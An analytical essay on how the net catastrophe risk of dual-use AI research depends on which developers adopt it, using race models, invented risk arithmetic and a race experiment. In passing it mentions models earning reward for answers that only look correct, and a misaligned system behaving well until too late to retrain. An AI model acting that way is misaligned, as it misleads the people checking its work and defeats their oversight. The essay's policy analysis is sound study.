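# How the Net Effect of Dual-Use AI Research Depends on Who Adopts It

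## Why the same result can reduce or increase risk

A dual-use result in AI research can make AI systems both safer and more capable. (Elsewhere, "dual-use" usually refers to civilian and military uses.) A method that lowers the danger from any one system may also bring more dangerous systems sooner. It could therefore raise or lower the overall chance of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of humans permanently losing control of a very capable system. The net effect depends partly on which developers adopt the result, which part of it they use, and how their competitors respond.

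For example, researchers might find a way to detect, during training, when a model is earning reward for answers that only look correct. A developer that fixed those rewards would get a model less prone to misleading the people who check its work. It would also get a better model for the same money, because less of the training would be wasted.

This result could reduce or increase risk, depending on who uses it. Suppose the researchers work for the developer with the most capable systems, and that developer is careful and keeps the method to itself. It then pulls further ahead of competitors who would have been more reckless in its place, which may well lower the chance of catastrophe. But a careless competitor might hire two of the researchers, run the method on more chips than their old employer owns, and apply it only to the tasks its customers pay for. That almost certainly raises the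 chance of catastrophe. If the researchers publish instead, all developers train stronger models sooner and have the chance to make them more honest, while their relative positions stay roughly the same. The net effect of publication is hard to judge without some numbers.

The safety part of a result is its use in making systems safer, and the capability part is its use in making them more capable. An adopter is a developer that uses the result in its own systems. Uptake is how much a given adopter gains from the result, counted separately for the two parts because a developer can take one and leave the other. A careful developer is one whose systems carry less risk at a given level of capability because it spends time and resources on safety. A company with a reputation for caution does not qualify if it releases systems as quickly as its rivals and with the same checks. The leader is the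 developer with the most capable systems, and a laggard is any developer behind it. Either can be careful or careless. Diffusion is the spread of a result from its originator to other developers through publication, replication, staff movement or copying. The exclusivity period is the time between a developer's first use of a result and its rivals' use of the same or an equivalent one.

### Differential technological development

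The standard advice about dangerous technology is to favour safety work over capability work. Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanobots before the nanobots.

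*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea using low-emission energy as the precedent. Its peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), addressed the idea to governments, philanthropic funders and companies. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the same work, classifies the technologies worth speeding up according to how they reduce risk. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a power plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute delivers the same benefit with less risk.

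The sorting works less well for a dual-use AI result, where the same method both reduces the risk and adds to it. Sandberg himself expects the strategy to work best when a safety technology acts directly on the problem and people can evaluate its effects, and to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

There is also some evidence that researchers have trouble telling safety progress from capability progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then measured how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks matched their capability rankings. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test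 meant to track human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this measure, the two supposed alignment benchmarks tested general capability about as much as the capability tests did.

That finding is a correlation across models, so it does not establish that any particular safety technique makes a model more capable. Both benchmarks also measure whether people like a model's answers, which is loosely connected to catastrophe at best. Still, a funder who wants Ren and colleagues' "differential safety progress" (improvement in safety out of proportion to other improvements) could easily fund capability by mistake.

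In the original paper, Bostrom remarks in passing that developments which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them. In that case they help by widening those countries' technological lead. The effect on security therefore also depends on who adopts a development. The "we" is awkward, because most countries and most AI companies would presumably identify themselves as responsible.

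### Adding up the risk across developers

Suppose that one developer will build the decisive system, the one whose arrival settles how things turn out because whoever controls it (or the system itself, if nobody does) can overtake or stop everyone else. Write pᵢ for the chance that developer i builds that system first, and qᵢ for the chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then

R = Σ pᵢqᵢ

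The assumption of a single winner goes back at least to the 2016 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, the team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster depends on the level of safety that team chose.

A new result can change the p's, the q's, or both:

ΔR = Σ qᵢΔpᵢ + Σ pᵢΔqᵢ + Σ ΔpᵢΔqᵢ

The sum of qᵢΔpᵢ is the selection effect, the change in risk from a change in who is likely to get there first. The sum of pᵢΔqᵢ is the within-developer effect, the change in risk from each developer becoming safer or riskier. The remaining term is an interaction, which is small when the changes are small. The p's add up to one because some developer must win, so any probability the leader gains is lost by its rivals. With one leader and a group of equally risky rivals, the selection effect is therefore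 the leader's gain multiplied by its q minus theirs. This lowers R if the leader is safer than its rivals and leaves R unchanged if their q's are equal.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, draw a distinction that matches these terms fairly well, though they write about states. They worry, among other things, that joint safety research may advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, and that it may advance a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. A general advance raises risk mostly through the q's, while a relative advance affects risk through the p's.

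The usual argument that a general advance raises the q's is that faster development leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research needs AI systems to study and work with, so if development runs twice as fast, researchers have each generation of systems for half as long before the next one replaces it. Fierce competition also gives developers a reason to move people and computing power from safety research to capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same two points about a race between states. Neither source estimates how much riskier a faster developer becomes, so the size of this effect is a guess in any calculation of this kind, including the one below.

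The numbers in this example are invented. A careful leader has a 0.5 chance of building the decisive system first, with a 0.1 chance of catastrophe if it does. Its rivals together have the other 0.5, with a 0.4 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is R = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. Now suppose a dual-use result appears, and assume for now that developers use only the capability part. The decisive system comes sooner whoever builds it, so everyone has less time for safety work. Each builder's chance of catastrophe, q, therefore rises by 10 percent, to 0.11 for the leader and 0.44 for the rivals.

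| Who gains from the capability part | Leader's p | Rivals' p | Total risk R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the result) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| The careful leader alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.242 |
| Everyone equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| The rivals alone | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.308 |

When only the leader gains, the selection effect is −0.03, the within-developer effect is +0.025 and the interaction is −0.003. The two large effects nearly cancel, so total risk falls by only 0.008. When only the rivals gain, the selection effect and the interaction change sign while the within-developer effect stays the same. Total risk then rises by 0.058, about seven times as much as it fell in the first case.

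This asymmetry matters for a leader that hopes to keep a discovery secret. On these numbers, making the discovery increases expected risk if there is more than about a 12% chance that theft or a few resignations will shift the advantage entirely to its rivals.

The leader's benefit is also fragile in other ways. It disappears if the shorter timeline raises every q by 14% instead of 10%, or if the rivals' original q is below roughly 0.27, because the gap between them and the leader is then too small for the selection effect to offset the lost time. A leader twice as safe as its rivals, with a q of 0.1 against their 0.2, would still raise total risk if it alone used this result. In the illustration, "careful" has to mean about three times as safe, which is a demanding standard and would be hard for an outsider to verify.

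### Adding the safety part

So far the result has looked bad because only one of its two parts was in use. If the capability part spreads equally, R becomes 0.275. How good must the safety part be to bring R back to 0.25?

If every developer adopts the safety part, it has to cut every q by about 9%. If only the careful leader adopts it, it has to cut the leader's q by about 45%, because the rivals account for 0.22 of the 0.275 and a method that only careful developers use doesn't reduce that portion. If only the rivals adopt it, cutting their q by about 11% is enough, so a modest safety method can do as much good when careless developers adopt it as an excellent one that only careful developers adopt.

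Careless developers are by definition the least likely to put resources into safety. They tend to adopt the safety part of a result when it is profitable, for instance because customers want a model that follows instructions, or when it can't be separated from the capability part. The capability benefit that makes a result dual-use then also leads the riskiest developers to adopt its safety part. This is a reason to favour some dual-use research over purer safety work that careless developers would ignore.

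However, Bucknall and colleagues note that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for deployment. A developer that would have held back an unreliable model may release it, or build its successor, once the visible faults are gone. If the method fixes the faults that customers notice but leaves the ones that could cause a catastrophe, the safety part has mostly had the effect of a capability part. A lower rate of visible errors is therefore weak evidence that q has fallen.

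The same arithmetic applies to the rival whose exclusive gain raised R to 0.308. If that rival also adopted the safety part, the method would have to lower the rival's q by about 22% to offset the increase, compared with 9% under equal diffusion. The required reduction is larger because the safety part must make up for both the lost time and the change in who is likely to win.

This analysis holds the developers' behaviour fixed, but in practice it will change. When only the leader gains from the capability part, R falls to 0.242, with the rivals' q at 0.44. If the rivals cut corners because the leader is pulling away, the benefit is gone once their q passes 0.46, a relative increase of less than 5%. There is some reason to expect this response. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind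 had a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option. How far real laggards would go presumably depends on how bad they think it would be for the leader to win, which race modellers call enmity.

The leader may also change its own behavior. It may use its lead to slow down and test more, which would lower its q. Or it may take more risks because a safety improvement has made each risky choice less dangerous, which is called risk compensation. The safety part would then provide less safety than its engineers measured.

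### One decisive developer, or risk from every developer

The formula fails if any developer's system can cause a catastrophe, not only the first system built. Delaying a careless developer then does not protect the rest of the world, because it can still lose control of a system it builds a year after the leader.

In that situation the p's drop out. If every developer eventually builds a dangerous system and the failures are independent, the risk is the chance that at least one of them fails:

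R = 1 − Π(1 − qᵢ)

With the invented figures and the rivals counted as a single developer, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. The capability part shortens everyone's time and raises the q's to 0.11 and 0.44, which increases the result to about 0.50. This increase is the same whoever gained the most, so there is no selection effect. The leader's head start, which reduced risk by three percentage points before, no longer reduces it in itself.

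A safety part reduces risk less if only the leader adopts it. To bring the risk back to the original 0.46, it would have to cut the leader's q by about two thirds, where 45% was enough before. Even a perfectly safe leader would leave a risk of 0.44, all of it from the rivals. The number of developers also matters. Ten independent developers, each as careful as the leader in the example, would together create a risk of about 65%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The count makes a single relevant developer look like a strong assumption, even though most of those programmes were surely never going to build anything dangerous.

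A gain that the careful leader keeps to itself can still help here. It can displace other developers, if customers, investors and talented staff go to the leader and a careless developer never builds its system. It can also protect against them, if the leader's systems find the security holes that a rogue system would exploit or help governments detect a dangerous project in time. In the example, protection that lowers the rivals' effective q by about 11% would cancel the lost time. Anyone who defends exclusivity in this setting therefore has to say what the leader will do with its advantage, whereas the single-winner formula counts the advantage itself as a benefit.

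Which picture is right depends on the technology, and reality could lie between the two. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats decisiveness as a matter of degree, so a small lead in performance matters more in a more decisive race. In a less decisive race, a technical gain changes the p's less, which weakens the case for concentrating it among careful actors even before counting the risk from everyone else.

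In the illustration, the leader's exclusive use of the capability part lowers risk by 0.008 if there is one decisive developer and raises it by about 0.042 if every developer is dangerous. Someone unsure which picture is right would need to be at least 84% confident in the single decisive developer for exclusive use to lower expected risk. This assumes the q's are the same in both worlds, which is a further simplification. The exact threshold means little, since it changes with every invented input, but it is well above one half because the leader's benefit was small to begin with.

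### Publication, restricted sharing and secrecy act on uptake

Publishing or withholding a method changes who can use it, how soon and how well, but not what it does to a model. The decision therefore affects net risk through uptake.

Publication comes closest to the row of the table in which everyone gains equally, but only closest. A method that makes training more efficient is worth more to a developer with more chips, and a published safety method does nothing at a company that leaves it on the shelf. Publication could even produce the outcome in which the rivals gain most, if they happen to be better placed to exploit the result than its originator. (Some models also treat publication as a way to remove the contest itself, on the ground that nobody races for an advantage that everybody has.)

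Secrecy delays only the developers that have no other way to get the result. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this for a related problem, the release of a model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run a copy). While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders look for substitutes, which they find at random times but at constant rates. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The probability that an actor still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the actor's rate. This is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders after one year, and 15% and 25% after two. Release helps only actors who would otherwise lack a substitute, so it helps defenders more at every date if the model is equally useful to both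 groups.

Commey cautions that this does not settle the matter in favour of release. Opportunistic misusers, who have almost no route to a substitute, get nearly the full benefit of open weights, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Each of the four release policies in the model is best for some inputs, and the rates are assumptions. Applying the argument to research results means replacing the adversaries with well-funded careless rivals, and the defenders with smaller careful developers and outside safety researchers, which is reasonable only as a rough analogy.

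Still, in practice, a leader that withholds a method its rivals will rediscover within months mainly keeps it from everyone else.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They say the answer depends partly on how likely attackers are to learn the same thing without the publication, and how well defenders can turn what they read into working protection. They also note that open research lets outsiders see some of what happens inside laboratories, and that without this nobody can hold a laboratory accountable for its safety. If outside scrutiny makes developers more careful, habitual secrecy raises the q's over time, including the secretive leader's own.

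Restricted sharing aims for a level of uptake between the two, where some developers adopt a result and others don't. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rival states can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than on research infrastructure or evaluations. For example, confirming how much computing power a training run used probably doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model.

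Restricted sharing also depends on timing. In Commey's model, early access gives selected defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Similarly, careful peers who receive a safety method from a developer have to build it into their systems before the capability part reaches everyone else.

The most attractive policy, publishing the safety part of a result and withholding the capability part, works when the two can be separated. They can't be separated for the hypothetical method for spotting rewards that a model has not earned, because a paper that explained how to stop a model from misleading its checkers would also explain how to train it more cheaply.

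## Race models: what a lead does to the leader and to its rivals

The arithmetic so far took each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe as given. Race models try to explain that chance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that most later work starts from in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). The developers in the model all have the same preferences, so one behaves more safely than another only because of its position in the race.

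### A bigger lead makes the leader safer

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' systems have no effect on the outcome, so the model describes a world with one decisive developer.

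Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close together, and almost any team can overtake the others by dropping its precautions.

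Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, the chance that its own system works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

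s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity e.

For example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

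Suppose a new research result adds 0.1 to the capability of whoever uses it. If only the leader uses it, the gap grows to 0.3 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If only the second team uses it, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If both use it, the gap and the chance of disaster stay the same. A third team's gain makes no difference unless it moves that team into second place.

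A laggard's gain does the most damage when it brings the laggard exactly level with the leader. With no gap, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain. A larger gain would put the laggard ahead and open a new gap, and a gain of 0.4 would bring the chance of disaster back to 60%.

This strengthens the case for keeping a result with the leader. In the earlier arithmetic, the leader's exclusive use of a capability gain reduced total risk only if the leader was about three times as safe as its rivals. Here the lead itself makes the leader safer, so it doesn't need to be inherently more careful than they are. The benefit comes from the within-developer effect instead of the selection effect.

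However, the model does not include time, so it cannot show a general advance reducing the time available for safety research. It also assumes that a narrow win is worth as much to the leader as an easy one, so the leader uses all of its spare lead for safety. A real company might prefer to use some of that lead to launch its product six months earlier.

Publication can also widen the gap. A new training method, for example, might help developers with more chips more. If such a method were published and raised every team's capability by 50%, the gap in the example would grow from 0.2 to 0.3. The leader would benefit as much as if it had kept a gain of 0.1 to itself.

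Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to reduce enmity. Sharing that narrows the gap can therefore still increase the leader's safety if it makes the teams friendlier. But if it halves the gap, it must also halve the enmity just to keep the leader's safety where it was.

### What the teams know about each other

Publishing a result also gives rivals some idea of how far ahead its originator is. Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table gives the results of their formulas for µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

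| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every version of the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close, and a small cut in safety only slightly improves its odds of winning. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take more risks, and sometimes all the teams are weak, so one of these risk-takers wins. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Which of these last two cases is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill counts toward winning.

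More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win a large race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the powerful system sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

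A published method that lets newcomers compete could therefore add risk even if it did not change the gap between the top teams. In the table, the chance of disaster rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five when everyone's capability is known.

Secrecy has risks too, so it would be a mistake for developers to simply hide how good their systems are. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. A peer-reviewed follow-up by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), finds that information about capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that rivals who discover they are far apart compete less. An actor that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises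 a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

### When a laggard cuts corners

In the Armstrong race with full information, the second team never builds anything and affects the outcome only as a threat. Real laggards do build technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models when a lagging state will deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal, so its exact thresholds deserve less weight than its reasoning.

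Its main result is that a laggard catching up can raise or lower the shared risk, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds off while it is behind and starts to deploy once it has caught up, which raises the risk. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles while it is behind, so catching up lowers the risk.

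A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A disaster does each side 1 unit of harm, losing the race does e units, and winning does none. The laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it rushes out the best system it can build, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5e if it rushes and e if it waits, so it rushes if e, its enmity, is above 0.4.

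A laggard with an enmity of 0.3 will therefore wait, because losing isn't bad enough to justify a one-in-five chance of disaster. A laggard with an enmity of 0.8 will rush. But if it were so weak that rushing gave it only a 2% chance of winning, it would wait too, because it would be accepting the same danger for almost no chance of winning.

If the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can deploy a system with the same 30% chance of winning but only a 4% chance of disaster. It also has an even chance of winning the rest of the race if it waits or if its attempt fails, so its expected loss from waiting is now only half of e. The system is now safe enough that both the moderate and the hostile laggard deploy it.

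| Type of laggard | Chance that it causes a disaster in one attempt, while behind | The same, after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately hostile, capable | 0% (it waits) | 4% |
| Very hostile, weak | 0% (it waits) | 4% |
| Very hostile, capable | 20% | 4% |

The improvement in the last row depends on the former laggard settling for the system it understands. If it could also build a more powerful system with a 20% chance of disaster, it would choose the riskier system if it won more than about 54% of the time. A reckless laggard also gives the leader a reason to hurry if finishing first would prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

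The Armstrong model, where a laggard that closes part of the gap always makes things worse, gives a different result because its laggard gains only capability. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard also learns how to reach a given level of performance more safely.

For a dual-use result, then, a lot depends on which part reaches the laggard. If the capability part alone reaches a weak and hostile laggard, it could move that laggard from the second row of the table to the third, from waiting to a 20% chance of disaster. If the safety part reaches a laggard that is already gambling, it could remove most of the danger. The leader could also reduce the risk by pulling so far ahead that the laggard gives up, but it would have to get all the way there. A lead that leaves the laggard frustrated and still capable is the worst case. (States could also strike a bargain in which the laggard gives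 up a technology in return for other knowledge, as *The IAEA Solution* proposes.)

Both models also rely on the laggard fearing disaster. They assume that a disaster is at least as bad for a team as losing. They also assume that it hurts every firm equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes about the Armstrong race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and players deploy as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. If this model is closer to the truth, a weak laggard would be less reassuring than the table suggests.

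### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. The most relevant study is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. The earlier discussion used its main finding as a reason to expect laggards to cut corners, but the study's details show that the finding is weaker than the title suggests.

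The experimenters recruited participants online and analysed data from 338 of them. Each played one of two companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a 100-point prize.

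A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. (The 10% group was a later addition.)

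The findings about race position come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. The clearest finding is that participants tended to imitate their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). This effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113). The effect also depended on the participant's own last move. If the participant had just played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates imply that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly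 more likely.

Unlike the disaster in the race models, the setback in this experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody had to weigh a disaster that would harm everyone. The setback also applied only to players who won or tied, so a participant who was far behind risked it by choosing Unsafe only if the choice let them catch up or win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a competitor who is behind and neglects safety can cause a disaster without winning.

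The experiment provides some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. For AI, this may matter more than the effect of a competitor's position in the race. If unsafe behaviour does spread, a careless developer is not only risky itself but also makes its rivals riskier. But the estimates are associations and don't isolate the causal effect of any one move. I would put little weight on the experiment as evidence about how much risk a real laggard would take.

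### Spending a safety improvement on speed

So far this section has mostly considered results that make developers more capable. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a hypothetical safety breakthrough that makes many AI systems controllable with little loss of performance. The researchers who discover it tell every relevant company and government, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

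One explanation is risk compensation, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes. In the model, a company chooses among systems with different levels of safety and performance, and the most powerful systems are the most dangerous. A breakthrough makes each system safer. The company could keep the same performance at lower risk, but competition pushes it to move to a more powerful system that used to be too dangerous.

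Seatbelts and bicycle helmets lead people to take somewhat more risk, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit. AI companies have a further reason to offset safety gains by taking more risk, because they may otherwise lose to a competitor that does.

Consider a version of the Armstrong race in which a published method removes a fixed share of the danger at every safety level, while precautions slow teams as much as before. Neither paper includes this change. With the gap still at 0.2 and the enmity at 0.5, cutting corners is less dangerous for the second team, so the leader has to reduce its own precautions to deter that team from trying it.

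| Share of the danger removed | Leader's chosen precautions, s | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if the leader had kept s at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 60% | 60% |
| One tenth | 0.29 | 64% | 54% |
| One sixth | 0.20 | 67% | 50% |
| One quarter | 0.20 | 60% | 45% |
| One half | 0.20 | 40% | 30% |

In this race, a method that removes a tenth of the danger makes a disaster more likely. A method has to remove more than a quarter of the danger to bring the risk below its starting level. The leader's precautions stop falling at 0.2 because at that level it would win even if the second team took no precautions. The second team has no precautions left to cut, so any further improvement in safety reduces the risk.

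The same thing happens in the safety-performance model when companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't trade extra safety for more performance. The developers who care least about safety are likely to be there already, so safety improvements help most in their case. Somewhat careful companies have held back some performance, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to use it.

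This supports the earlier point that a modest safety method can do a lot of good if careless developers adopt it, but the support is weakest for dual-use results. The model assumes that a safety improvement leaves the boundary where it is. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges in a footnote that an improvement that pushes the boundary outwards would bring back some risk compensation, and a dual-use result pushes it outwards by definition. Modeling Cooperation expects less risk compensation in this case than from companies operating well short of the boundary, which seems reasonable but is an assumption.

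I would also not take the rise from 60% to 67% in the table too seriously. In the safety-performance model, a safety improvement increases total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this plausible in the model but very unlikely in practice. The adapted race has similar special features, so I find a partial loss of the benefit much easier to believe than a complete reversal.

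The type of safety improvement matters too. Suppose the method halves the speed lost for each unit of safety, instead of making carelessness less dangerous. The leader can then use its gap of 0.2 to double its safety to s = 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. This effect also depends on how the race works. In an example from the web app, total safety rises only once the cost of making systems controllable has fallen far enough for companies to hit the boundary.

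*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar conclusion about states. When a state isn't already deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making them safer. But nobody has measured the size of this effect among AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation* works through the economics using an AI lab as its example, and its author says they don't know whether to expect a large or small effect in AI.

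I think the possibility of risk compensation is a reason to check what developers do with a safety improvement, but only a weak reason to withhold one. Withholding small safety results until they add up to a large one could be right if all developers were fairly careful and closely matched. In practice, it would deny those results to the careless developers who would benefit from them immediately, and people outside a company can't easily tell how much performance it is holding back.

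### When only careful developers adopt a safety measure

Risk compensation is a worry about safety methods that everyone adopts. By contrast, the post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that only cautious companies adopt the extra tests and safeguards that safety research produces, unless governments require them. In this argument, cautious companies slow down while reckless ones don't, so a reckless company eventually takes the lead.

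In the earlier example, a careful leader and its rivals have even odds of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if the leader wins and 0.4 if a rival does. A new safeguard that halves the leader's 0.1 but slows it down would increase total risk if the delay lowered the leader's chance of winning by more than about seven percentage points. Even a safeguard that made the leader perfectly safe would increase total risk if it lowered that chance by more than 12.5 points.

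That calculation assumes a single decisive developer and ignores any benefit from the decisive system arriving later. If every developer's system is dangerous, halving the leader's risk reduces the total from 0.46 to 0.43, however far the leader falls behind. The post's argument is therefore strongest in the setting where a careful developer's lead is most useful.

The post rests on four premises, which are not equally strong.

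The first premise is that companies with more capable AI systems improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own systems for research. If so, a small delay could grow into a large disadvantage. But a careful company that was ahead would benefit from the same process, so the premise makes early differences matter more without favouring reckless companies. According to the post, though, the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different approaches to safety. This suggests that the process has been weak so far, or that safety has done little to slow companies down.

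The second premise is that cautious companies develop more slowly. The post calls this perhaps the weakest premise, and I agree. Still, safety tests use computing power, a failed test can mean retraining a model, and a cautious company may refuse profitable contracts. The post gives the example of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which the US government designated a supply chain risk. The post says this designation prevents federal contractors from using Anthropic's products.

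On the other hand, some safety work costs little or pays for itself. Better methods may make tests cheaper to run. Businesses may prefer a supplier whose models don't leak their data, and a reckless company may lose more time to a serious failure than its careful rival lost to testing. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, one reader argues that developers have a reason to make their systems safe in at least some respects, because they won't work well in the real world otherwise. The hypothetical method for detecting unearned rewards is an extreme case, since a company that refused to use it would waste money.

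A fair reply in the post is that the safety customers pay for may have little to do with preventing catastrophe. A badly misaligned system might also behave well until it was too late to retrain it, and then the reckless company would never suffer the useful setback. So the second premise probably holds for expensive safeguards against rare disasters but fails for many dual-use results, which careless developers will adopt for commercial reasons. The problem in those cases is the risk compensation described above.

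The third premise, that reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe, is close to true by definition, but it matters how much more likely they are. A safeguard that slows a careful company does little harm if its rivals are almost as safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. The premise also implies that recklessness is a fixed trait. In the Armstrong race, any company that pulled far enough ahead would become careful. I doubt that a company with a habit of skipping tests would change so easily, but some of its haste may well come from the competition.

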